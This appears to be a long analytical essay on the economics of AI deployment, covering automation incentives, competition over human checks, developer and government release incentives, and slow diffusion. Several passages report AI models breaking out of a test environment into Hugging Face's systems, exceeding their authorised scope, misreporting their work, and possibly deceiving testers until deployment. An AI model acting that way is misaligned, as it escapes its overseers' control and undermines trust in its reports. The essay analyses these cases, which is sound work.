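Interest rates pose a harder problem. If income moves from workers to owners, who save more of it, the extra saving should push interest rates down until someone borrows the money and spends it on, say, buildings or machines. That spending replaces the lost demand, so under standard economics there is no need for a corrective tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede this for an economy without frictions, but argue that the loss is real if rates are already near zero and can't fall enough, or if displaced workers can't borrow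 against future earnings. Their model has no interest rate, so they make this argument, too, outside the model. Heavy borrowing to build data centres would tend to hold rates up, which makes the near-zero case less likely while the construction lasts.

Some of the published criticism concerns policy. Scott, a basic-income advocate who founded the Income To Support All Foundation, accepts the core idea but disputes the conclusion about universal basic income. In the model, a basic income raises demand without changing what a firm gains from its next layoff, so firms automate just as much. Even if Scott is right about its merits, that wouldn't give firms a reason to automate less. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) examines whether the erosion of workers' skills changes the result, and finds the same automation rates. If layoffs crowd the job market, each firm slightly lowers the recovery rate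 r for every displaced worker in the sector. If automation erodes skills, the firm lowers r by the full amount, but only for the workers it lays off itself, and the two differences cancel out exactly.

### Automating, and automating too much

Most of these objections imply that l is smaller than Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suppose. But a smaller l makes firms automate slightly more, since they have less to lose. In the example, setting l to zero raises the automation rate from 57% to 60%. The objections therefore undermine the claim that firms automate *too much*, but they give no reason to expect less AI.

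When l is zero, a monopolist also automates 60%, so competition no longer makes any difference in the basic model. The two bookkeeping companies still face pressure, because each can lose customers to a cheaper rival even if total demand doesn't fall. The basic model leaves out this pressure because it gives every firm the same price and the same fixed output.

The gap can also close as AI improves. If integration became so easy that k fell to 30, both formulas would give 100%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that once AI can cheaply replace most human labour, automating everything maximises joint profit, leaving the problem of how to share the income. This case is the closest to human-level AI, so the trap is mainly a problem during the transition to it.

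The exception is AI that is only slightly cheaper than people. Suppose it saved $20 a task, integration were free, and each automated task reduced sales across all firms by $30, with the firm that automated it losing $3 of that. Each firm would still automate everything, because it would save more than it lost from its own automation. But once every firm had automated, each would lose $30 in sales for every $20 it saved, leaving it $10 a task worse off than if none had automated.

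Besides lost demand, firms could ignore the risk that automation leads to revolt. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a society in which automation raises the owners' share of income and makes a workers' revolt more likely. Firms deciding separately ignore their contribution to that risk, so a state run purely for the owners would want to limit automation. The state could also repress political action, which would allow more automation. The paper finds that the state generally prefers repression, unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or the economy has very little capital.

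Firms can also automate too little. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) starts from the fact that an AI system often has to learn a job from the person doing it. In April 2026, Meta installed software that recorded employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens as training data. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme, and Meta had scaled it back by June.

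In Gans and Landry's model, workers can keep doing their jobs while withholding what the AI needs to learn, for example by dealing with customers on unrecorded channels. Dismissal is a weaker threat to someone whose job will end anyway, so the firm has to pay more to keep them working. If it can only offer wages, it may train AI more slowly and adopt it less often than is efficient. A guaranteed bonus on completion removes this inefficiency. So it is unclear whether competition produces too much automation overall, even if most firms have good reasons to automate something.

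### Competition over human checking

Competition can also lead firms to delegate more authority to AI, because a firm can undercut its rivals by removing human checks. In the earlier tax return example, the human check cost $12, more than the $8 spent on compute.

Whether dropping the check saves a firm money depends on who bears the cost of mistakes. Suppose a serious mistake costs $1,000, the AI makes one in 2% of returns, and the check would catch them all. The check then prevents $20 of damage per return on average and costs $12, so it's worth keeping. But if clients bear half the damage and can't tell which firms check, the check saves the firm only $10. The firm gains $2 a return by dropping it and can lower its price, while a rival that keeps the check has to charge more for a benefit clients can't see.

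This is also an externality, but it harms clients instead of rival firms, and it doesn't depend on layoffs, total demand or interest rates. Firms could automate the right amount and still check the results too little.

According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) find in the working paper *The human-AI contracting paradox* that giving people an incentive to oversee AI properly becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI gets more reliable. To see how this could happen, suppose that reading a return carefully takes effort the checker values at $5, and the employer can only reward checkers for mistakes they find. A reward of $100 per mistake is enough if one return in 20 contains a mistake, but the reward has to be $5,000 if only one in 1,000 does. The employer could instead slip in faulty returns to see who notices them, but preparing those and reviewing the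 results also costs money.

Firms compete on speed as well as wage costs. An insurer whose staff approve each claim the next morning may lose customers to one whose AI pays within a minute. To keep up, the slower insurer can give each employee more claims per hour until approval is nearly automatic, much like the radiologist confirming 150 proposals in a shift. Its rules would still require human approval, but in practice the AI would decide most claims.

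### Where competition doesn't force adoption

Some firms can ignore a cheaper rival, or never face one. A water company with a legal monopoly won't lose its customers by keeping its billing staff. But protected firms can still save money by automating, which is why the monopolist in the Layoff Trap automates 30% of its tasks. It would automate nothing if s fell below l. If the saving were $10 a task and l were still $30, firms in a market of three or fewer would leave all the work to people, while firms in a market of ten would each automate 7% of their tasks.

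Firms that pay for their own mistakes have a reason to be careful. Suppose an unchecked error in a bridge design costs the engineering firm $1 million, and the AI makes such an error in one of every 10,000 designs. The average loss is $100 a design, so a check that catches these errors saves money if it costs less than that, and a rival that skips it will have higher costs on average. This only holds if the firm can pay for the loss. A small company that would go bankrupt after one failure doesn't bear most of the loss, so it may take the risk.

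Customers may also pay extra for human work. If clients will pay $50 more for advice from a person, the $60 saving from using AI shrinks to $10, and the firm may not bother. But the premium depends on clients knowing who did the work. It seems more likely to last for a live performance than for a written report, which a firm could produce with AI and sell under a consultant's name.

A firm's size also affects whether it should automate. MIT Sloan's *Scale makes firms’ automation efforts worth the investment* points out that automating pays only if a firm does the task often enough to spread the fixed costs. If an AI system costs $30,000 to set up and saves $30 per tax return, an accountant has to do 1,000 returns to break even. An accountant with 200 clients might reasonably wait, though this could change, because a software company can build the system once and sell it to thousands of accountants.

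### What firms have gained, and what layoffs can show

If the argument from competition is right, firms that use AI should gain customers or profits at the expense of similar firms that don't. Evidence on individual workers is only indirectly relevant to this. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, describes AI's effect on worker productivity as mixed but generally positive, and says that firms are adopting AI faster than before, but unevenly. Higher productivity can give a firm lower costs than its rivals, but if they all have the same tools, it may only lower prices.

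Comparing the profits of adopters and other firms wouldn't show that AI gave adopters an advantage either. Early adopters may be well-run, growing companies that would have pulled ahead anyway. A convincing test would follow similar firms from before any of them adopted AI, then compare the prices, sales and market shares of adopters with those of the others. Without such a test, the claim that adopters beat their rivals rests mainly on economic reasoning.

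The Layoff Trap would produce a more unusual pattern, with mass layoffs and falling profits in the same industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say displacement hasn't yet reached the scale needed to cause this, and they present the trap as a vulnerability, not a description of the current economy.

The best-known layoffs attributed to AI came in February 2026, when the payments company Block announced that it would cut about 4,000 of its more than 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Block's gross profit had risen 24% in a year, so it was not obviously in trouble, and its shares rose 18% the day after the announcement, according to AI Central's *Much Ado About... What, Precisely?*.

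The newsletter described the story as suspiciously tidy because the announcement came four days after a widely read essay predicted this kind of spiral. The rise in the share price suggests that investors reward firms for replacing staff with AI, which is one of the pressures described above. But it also gives executives a reason to credit AI with cuts they would have made anyway, for example to undo earlier over-hiring. The profit figures don't show that AI could do the work, because they cover a period when the staff were still there. Better evidence would be Block keeping up its output for a year or two without rehiring, along with records of which tasks AI took over.

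Other announcements have the same weakness, because employers choose which reasons to give. The March version of *The AI Layoff Trap* cites more than 100,000 technology layoffs in 2025, with AI named as a primary driver in over half. Planet Earth and Beyond's *Our AI Fears Have Been Confirmed* quotes the consultancy Oxford Economics as finding no sign that firms were replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. This is weak evidence, since it is a second-hand report in a polemical newsletter, but it fits SIEPR's view that the effect on overall employment is probably small.

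Changes in hiring may be more informative than announced layoffs. Fortune reports a Stanford finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% in relative terms after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI, replies that entry-level jobs grew where AI helps workers instead of replacing them, which is compatible with the Stanford finding. A firm can also automate a lot of work without dismissing anyone, by leaving posts empty when people retire or by growing without hiring. Announced layoffs could therefore exaggerate AI's role at companies like Block and miss it entirely at others.

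## Why developers and governments favour release

Firms can only adopt AI that a developer is willing to supply. Developers usually are willing, because most of their spending doesn't depend on how many customers they have.

Anthropic disclosed its costs in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, but only $2.4 billion of that went on serving paying customers, according to *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026). Its revenue was about $16.3 billion, so serving customers took roughly 15 cents of each dollar, leaving 85 cents that could go towards research, training and salaries.

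With costs like these, profit depends heavily on sales volume. A developer with $10 billion of fixed costs and $8 billion of sales keeps $6.8 billion after serving its customers, and loses $3.2 billion overall. If its sales double, it keeps $13.6 billion and makes a $3.6 billion profit. Anthropic has made a similar move from loss to profit. El Cronista's *Anthropic Goes Public* reports an operating loss of $8.1 billion for 2025, then a first operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. The company still had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) attributes most of it to a rise in the value of bonds that convert into Anthropic shares.

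These figures aren't equally reliable. A US prospectus normally contains audited accounts for full years and unaudited ones for part of a year, so the half-year numbers are probably unaudited. Companies calculate annual run rates by scaling up revenue from a short recent period, so the $81 billion run rate that Anthropic gave for the end of October isn't a year's actual revenue. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, and the latest figures for its revenue come from unnamed sources.

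Anthropic has also promised to spend about $900.9 billion, much of it on compute, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The $70.7 billion is 87% of a year's revenue at October's rate. Anthropic owes much of the money even if nobody uses the chips, and most of its customers pay for what they use and can stop. But it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to cover nearly two years of payments at $70.7 billion a year. The commitments give Anthropic a strong reason to keep selling, but holding one model back for a few months wouldn't bankrupt it.

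### What a delay costs

Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. If Anthropic had released them six months later, many customers would have kept using older models, so it would have lost less than 80% of its sales. But Grandhi notes that many customers have no long-term contract, so they could have moved to a rival instead.

Suppose a new model earns $2 billion a month while it is the best available and $500 million a month once a rival matches it. If the rival needs four months to catch up, the developer earns $8 billion during its lead. If the developer spends two of those months on extra safety tests, it earns only $4 billion during its lead. But if the rival also waits two months, the developer still gets its four-month lead and earns the $8 billion later. A delay therefore costs a developer much less when its rivals delay too.

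Developers' leads seem to be short. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* observes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed ahead for long, and cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Models that trail the leader can still attract users. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of text traffic in August, although Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending. Many weaker developers therefore have reason to continue, which makes it harder for any group of developers to agree to wait.

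### Carlsmith's account of the incentives

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to predict what gaining power would let them do. He assumes that people will want to automate advanced work in general, and asks whether they will also want systems that can plan and have this understanding. He estimates an 80% chance that, if such systems are feasible and affordable, there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.

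His main reason is that planning is useful. Someone launching a product or running an experiment has to choose actions by their likely results, often with little room for trial and error. A system that can't do this will be useless for a lot of valuable work. Training one general planner and adapting it to many jobs may also be cheaper than building a separate system for each. And the ability to plan may emerge in a sophisticated system even if nobody aimed for it.

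Carlsmith counts all of these as incentives and compares them to the market for tables. If flammable wood is the cheapest material, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would be just as happy with fireproof ones.

The best reason for doubt is that a set of narrow systems might do the same work. To replace a chief executive, for example, one system could generate plans, a second could predict their effect on earnings, a third could judge whether they were legal, and a fourth could divide them into tasks. But Carlsmith points out that the combination would be pursuing the company's long-term profit even if none of the four systems were, so splitting up the work doesn't necessarily avoid building a planner. Splitting it up does make it easier to give some of the parts to people, at least until the people become the slowest part.

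Carlsmith wrote this in 2021, when language models could do little independent work. Grandhi now attributes growth in Anthropic's sales to Claude Code, its programming agent, as agents take on longer and more complex tasks. This growth supports the part of the argument about planning, but it is weaker evidence that customers will pay for strategic awareness.

The 80% covers only the incentive to use these systems, and a strong barrier could still prevent wide deployment. The figure for the incentive to use human-level AI of any kind should be higher on Carlsmith's assumptions, because it would also count narrow systems that don't plan.

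### When harmful systems get released

Carlsmith doesn't expect developers to release systems that obviously misbehave. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that kills pets, for example. Failures are also expensive for the company responsible. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly, plus tens of billions in cancelled orders. He worries about a system that is useful and behaves well in every test, then seeks power in a situation that the tests didn't cover. The more useful a system proves during testing, the harder it becomes for its developer not to release it.

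A developer is more likely to release human-level AI if it would not bear most of the resulting harm, or if it fears that a competitor will overtake it while it runs more tests. If it cuts its testing to keep up, the competitor has a reason to do the same.

The number of developers also matters, because only one of them has to be careless for a dangerous system to be released. If each had an independent 5% chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one would do so is 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty. In reality the chances aren't independent, as Carlsmith acknowledges. If safe systems turn out to be easy to build, for example, the chance will be lower for every developer.

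Finally, the system itself might deceive its testers. If it has long-term goals that it could pursue better once deployed, it has a reason to behave well until then. A good test result would then be weaker evidence of safety than it is for a bridge or an aeroplane, which can't change its behaviour to pass a test.

Carlsmith does not treat any of this as inevitable. Drug companies also compete to be first, yet he sees no general collapse in drug safety, possibly because regulation and legal liability set a high enough minimum standard. A similar minimum for AI would make the competitive pressure much less dangerous.

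### A release that pays only for the developer

Consider a developer that has to choose between releasing a model now and testing it for another six months. All the figures are invented. An immediate release adds $3 billion to its profit, and customers gain $4 billion beyond what they pay. But it carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage, which the tests would have prevented. The developer can pay at most $100 billion before it goes bankrupt. In billions of dollars, the expected results are

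developer: 3 − (0.01 × 100) = +2

society: 3 + 4 − (0.01 × 1,000) = −3

The developer gains from an immediate release if the chance of an accident is below 3%, but society gains only if it is below 0.7%. If the chance is between 0.7% and 3%, a developer that knows the risk and cares only about profit will release the model too early. Society's threshold falls to 0.4% if the developer would only be taking the $3 billion from its rivals.

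The developer might reply that a less careful rival will release something anyway. If the rival's model has a 2% chance of causing the same accident, and an early release would persuade the rival to wait, then releasing now halves the risk. That could be a good reason in a particular case. But every developer that considers itself the most careful can make this argument, and an early release might just as easily lead the rival to release sooner.

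Developers can also be too cautious. Carlsmith suggests that self-driving cars may become common only once they are safer than they needed to be to justify replacing human drivers. Carmakers have a reason to wait, because they pay for the crashes their cars cause without earning money for all the crashes they prevent.

### What governments want

Governments could make developers delay release or pay for more of the damage AI causes, but they have their own reasons to want AI in use. AI that does work more cheaply can raise output, which voters notice as higher incomes or better public services. If a country rejects AI, its industries may lose customers to foreign competitors.

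More tax revenue is a less reliable reason for governments to favour release. Suppose a worker earns $100,000 and pays $30,000 in tax, and AI can do the job for $40,000. Even if the employer's saving and the AI supplier's entire fee were profit taxed at the US federal rate of 21%, the government would collect only $21,000, or $12,600 if the supplier is abroad. Leaving aside taxes on dividends, the government gains revenue only if the worker finds another job or AI increases total output. A finance ministry therefore has a clearer reason to want AI developers in its own country than to want AI to replace workers there.

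Military advantage depends partly on speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. An officer who has to approve each recommendation slows the system down. A state that fears a faster enemy therefore has a reason to buy AI and to delegate authority to it. Liao also warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

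Fear of a rival can produce two different situations. In the first, each state would deploy military AI even if it knew the other was holding back, because it would gain an advantage. A promise to hold back would then achieve little unless someone could enforce it. In the second, each state would prefer that neither deployed it but can't be sure what the other is doing, so inspections and regular talks could help much more. Outsiders can't easily tell which situation the United States and China are in, and it may differ between, say, nuclear command and drone targeting.

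The US government is fairly clearly against slowing AI down. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed any global rules to "control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's preferred word for AI. He called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that "we have to watch it". Some US politicians strongly disagree, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development. The government did place some limits on frontier models in 2026. It also restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, but those controls are meant to slow a rival's AI, so they are poor evidence that the United States would slow its own.

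In September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the aims of the talks. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* summarises them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents. After the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the summit included this agreement.

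None of those aims limits how widely either country uses AI. China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing the technology, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The talks could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and they might build the trust that a real limit would need, but both governments seem to expect to keep deploying AI.

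### When developers have held back

Developers did hold back several times in 2026, most visibly at OpenAI. In July its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт reported in *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* suggested that this might be the company's last major release for a while.

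Later that month OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra.

The troubles of the autumn seem to have delayed the next release to customers by a few weeks. GPT-6 Astra had come out a little under two months after OpenAI's previous major models, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed about eleven weeks later. This comparison is weak because it relies on a single earlier interval.

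OpenAI's stated reason for withholding GPT-6.1 is also consistent with ordinary self-interest. It said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Those are safety problems, but also defects in a product that companies buy to work unsupervised. OpenAI had earlier reported that, in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The next version, GPT-6.1, fell short on scope, so a good result from one model gives little assurance about later ones.

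Giving up money that customers were eager to pay would be better evidence of a developer's restraint, and there are some examples. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only a limited release, and OpenAI's Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity work that some customers would gladly buy. Anthropic also estimates that customers it cut off in August for breaking its policies had provided 5–7% of its revenue between January and September. On revenue of roughly $33 billion for those nine months, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. These limits cost developers money, but they mostly affect particular customers and dangerous uses, and wouldn't stop an insurer from using the same models to process claims.

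Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace frontier AI development, and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of its research. In a passage that Yeni Şafak quotes, Anthropic warns investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors.

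The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a reasonable position, since a pause by a developer in second place may just leave development to its competitors. But it means that Anthropic would pause mainly when it could do so without losing its lead. A developer four months ahead can stop for two months and still be first, while one that is two weeks ahead can't. If no developer holds the lead for long, Anthropic will seldom meet the condition for pausing.

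Anthropic's leaders could give up a good deal of profit without being outvoted. The company is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, and its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its leaders still ask for the whole industry to slow down together, which suggests that fear of losing ground to rivals, more than pressure from shareholders, keeps them from slowing down alone.

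Amodei's proposal makes sense on those terms, because each developer loses much less from a shared delay than from delaying alone. In the cases so far, developers have accepted delays of weeks and losses of a few per cent of revenue. No developer in these cases permanently gave up a model that customers wanted for ordinary work without soon offering a replacement. The response to a much worse accident might be different, and OpenAI has said it is ready to slow down again if it can't ensure enough control.

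### Keeping the model instead of selling it

A developer might sometimes earn more by keeping its best model to itself and competing with its would-be customers. Suppose it can earn $13 for each set of accounts by selling AI to bookkeeping firms, or $50 by doing the accounts itself. If it could supply the whole market by selling AI, it would need to win more than 26% of the market to earn more by doing the accounts itself.

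The developer would have to win that many bookkeeping clients before another developer offers the existing firms an equally good model. If the lead lasts four months, the plan probably fails. The strategy is more promising where a short lead produces something that lasts, such as a patent on a drug. Anthropic is expanding into life sciences, healthcare, finance and law, and has bought a company called Coefficient Bio. That could be an early sign of this strategy, although a developer might also buy such a company to learn what drug makers want from its products.

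The clearest opportunity for using a model in-house is AI research, where a better model can help build the next one. Anthropic already spends most of its compute budget on things other than serving customers, about 73% in the first half of 2026. A model that stays in-house can still do damage. The model that played the main role in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research system that OpenAI never meant to release.

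But a developer can use a model for its own research and also sell it. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, the first of its public models to reach that level, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). This was probably the model most worth keeping from competitors, but OpenAI put it on sale for $8 per million input tokens, $2 less than it had charged for GPT-6 Astra in September.

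## What delays use once the capability exists

When a developer puts its best model on sale, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, firms can buy it that day, but most will take far longer to change how they work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, however fast the models improve. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so they expect people to use it almost everywhere eventually. They differ from people who expect rapid change on how long this will take and how much people will let AI decide.

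### Why a better model doesn't immediately change work

Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" to mean developing new AI methods, such as language models, and "innovation" to mean making products from those methods. They use "adoption" for a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and "diffusion" for the wider process by which adoption spreads. Diffusion may require firms to change their structure or legislatures to change the law. Narayanan illustrates these terms with programming in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank. A language model is the method, an AI code editor is the product, and early adopters use the editor to make simple apps.

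Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method takes 2 years to develop, products based on it take 3, staff need 5 to learn to use them well, and firms need 15 to reorganise. The whole process takes 25 years, and it would still take 23 if AI could develop the method instantly.

This is why Narayanan and Kapoor don't think their view depends on AI progress stalling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they found it strange that readers had warmed to their essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, because one weak release doesn't support their forecast any more than one breakthrough would refute it. They say recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, wouldn't refute it either, because a system can't remove a legal or institutional obstacle by improving its own design.

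But if AI could also build the products, train the staff and plan the reorganisation, the other 23 years would shrink too. The guide concedes in a footnote that its whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement, though it describes the field as nowhere close. That judgement is harder to defend now that OpenAI rates one of its public models "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, even if such a model still falls well short of improving itself unaided.

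### Caution where mistakes are expensive

Narayanan and Kapoor draw much of their evidence from software that predicts what will happen to individuals, for example whether a defendant will commit another crime. They listed about 50 such applications and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, usually regressions with a few hand-picked inputs. Institutions could have used newer methods but stayed with models they could understand.

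"AI as Normal Technology" also describes a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In the tests, the tool could therefore use information that wouldn't exist yet when a hospital needed the prediction.

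Scott Alexander and the team behind the AI 2027 scenario reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, whereas the boldest will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay for it, connect it to its records and train its doctors, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can just type a treatment plan into a chatbot. Alexander, a doctor, reports that he and a growing number of his colleagues do this regularly.

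It is unclear how many doctors use chatbots in clinical work. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The gap is so large that the two studies probably used different questions or sampled very different doctors, and both are too old to describe practice in late 2026.

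Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to doctors getting second opinions from AI, since even an unreliable system can help catch mistakes. They point out that a doctor who asks for one still makes the decision and can be sued for malpractice. So AI can reach most doctors within a few years without being given authority to make any decisions itself. The behavior of bold users is good evidence of how quickly AI spreads, but it doesn't show that hospitals would let AI prescribe.

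### What held up the electric factory

Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul A. David, who found that electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics until about 1920, nearly 40 years later. Factory owners had reason to adopt it slowly, because electrification didn't save them much at first.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine typically turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power to each machine. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft and belts had much the same factory as before. The large gains came when firms redesigned the whole layout around production lines. They also had to change how they organised, hired and trained workers, who now had more autonomy. Firms had to experiment to find out what worked, which took a long time.

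Unlike electric power, AI can save an employer a lot of money even if nothing else about the job changes. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers who cost $60,000 each, and human-level AI could do their jobs for a quarter of that. The insurer would save $4.5 million a year without changing its forms or procedures. It might gain much more by redesigning its business around AI, for example by settling small claims within a minute. That could easily take twenty years, but the insurer wouldn't wait until then to start saving on claims handling.

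Electrification is therefore stronger evidence for a delay in the full economic gains from AI than for slow adoption by firms. Productivity statistics could look disappointing for decades even while AI did a large share of the work.

### A new machine or a new colleague

Firms take on skilled immigrants in weeks or months, because a newcomer who is already educated can work out what an employer needs and step into an existing job without the firm being reorganized. If human-level AI resembles such a newcomer more than a new kind of machine, the history of electrification is the wrong guide, and firms may not need decades to absorb it. Such a system could also help start new companies, so adoption would depend less on the decisions of existing managers.

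Most software so far has been what economists call a complement to workers, which is partly why its benefits took so long to appear. A terminology database, for example, makes a translator faster only after the translator learns to use it. Machine translation can be a substitute for the translator, and a publisher can switch to it in an afternoon.

This is the best argument against slow deployment, but the comparison with immigrants also shows its limits. Newcomers usually find some work quickly, but a surgeon who trained abroad may spend years getting a licence, and a bank won't let a stranger, however talented, run a trading desk in the first month. Employers need evidence about newcomers before giving them much authority, and gathering it takes time.

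The argument also depends on how much of each job the AI can do. Suppose a claims handler's job consists of 20 tasks, and the AI can do 18 of them. The insurer can't just replace the handler. It has to combine the remaining two tasks from each of ten handlers into a new job for one person. That requires a reorganisation, though probably a smaller one than rebuilding a factory. If the AI could do all 20 tasks, as Korinek's stricter definition requires, the insurer could skip this step. Human-level AI as defined here can do most tasks but not all of them, so the comparison with a new hire works best for more capable systems.

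But firms will already have used systems slightly below human level, and some will have connected them to their software, decided who supervises them and rewritten a few jobs. If AI improves as continuously as Mertens and colleagues found, much of the reorganisation could happen before AI reaches human level.

### Which delays would remain

Some delays exist only because today's AI is worse than a person at the work, and human-level AI would by definition end them. Others would also hold up a fully competent human newcomer, so there is no reason to expect better AI to remove them.

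**Integration** is mostly a delay that better AI removes. Turning a model into a useful product takes a lot of ordinary programming. Narayanan and Kapoor note that social media recommender systems can need about a million lines of code besides the models. OpenAI sends its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. Human-level AI could write most of this code, and until the code was ready, it could use the same screens as a human clerk.

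AI can't make people agree on a change. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the harm in not replacing it. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide attributes this sort of problem to institutions and coordination, so cheaper programmers wouldn't solve it.

Managers also have to decide what they want AI to do. The OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* reports interviews with organisations that help firms adopt AI. These organisations stressed that firms are unsure whether the investment will pay off, and that managers often struggle to see which of their problems AI could solve. Managers also underestimate how much of the firm they will have to change. Poor data and a lack of skills hold firms back too. A capable AI consultant could help with most of these problems, but managers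 would still have to trust its advice.

**Local knowledge** is harder to judge. Much of what a firm knows isn't written down, such as which customer always pays late and which supplier will rush an order. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI developers to have to learn this separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation, because firms may not want to share sensitive data. As a warning, they point to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to learn to drive because their mistakes could kill people. By contrast, AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

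The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because current AI needs so much data, and future systems may need much less. This is a good reply for human-level AI, because a new bookkeeper learns a firm's habits within months by asking colleagues, and a system that couldn't do the same wouldn't match the bookkeeper. If one copy could pass on what it learned to the others, the firm would only have to teach it once. Some employees may refuse to help, though, as Meta found when it recorded its staff.

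**Reliability** would seem to be solved by definition, because human-level AI makes about as few mistakes as people do. But the buyer has to find that out. To be 95% confident that the chance of a serious mistake is below p, a hospital needs roughly

n = 3 / p

independent cases in a row without one. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, that is 30,000 cases. At 300 cases a day, one hospital needs 100 days, while 100 similar hospitals pooling their results need only one. If the harm takes five years to appear, however, they all have to wait five years. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model several times, and results from an old model may not apply to the new one.

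Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. A thousand accountants might each misread a different tax rule, which scatters the damage, but if a thousand copies of one model misread the same rule, every return that depends on it is wrong. A large firm may therefore hesitate to use a model even if its average error rate equals a person's.

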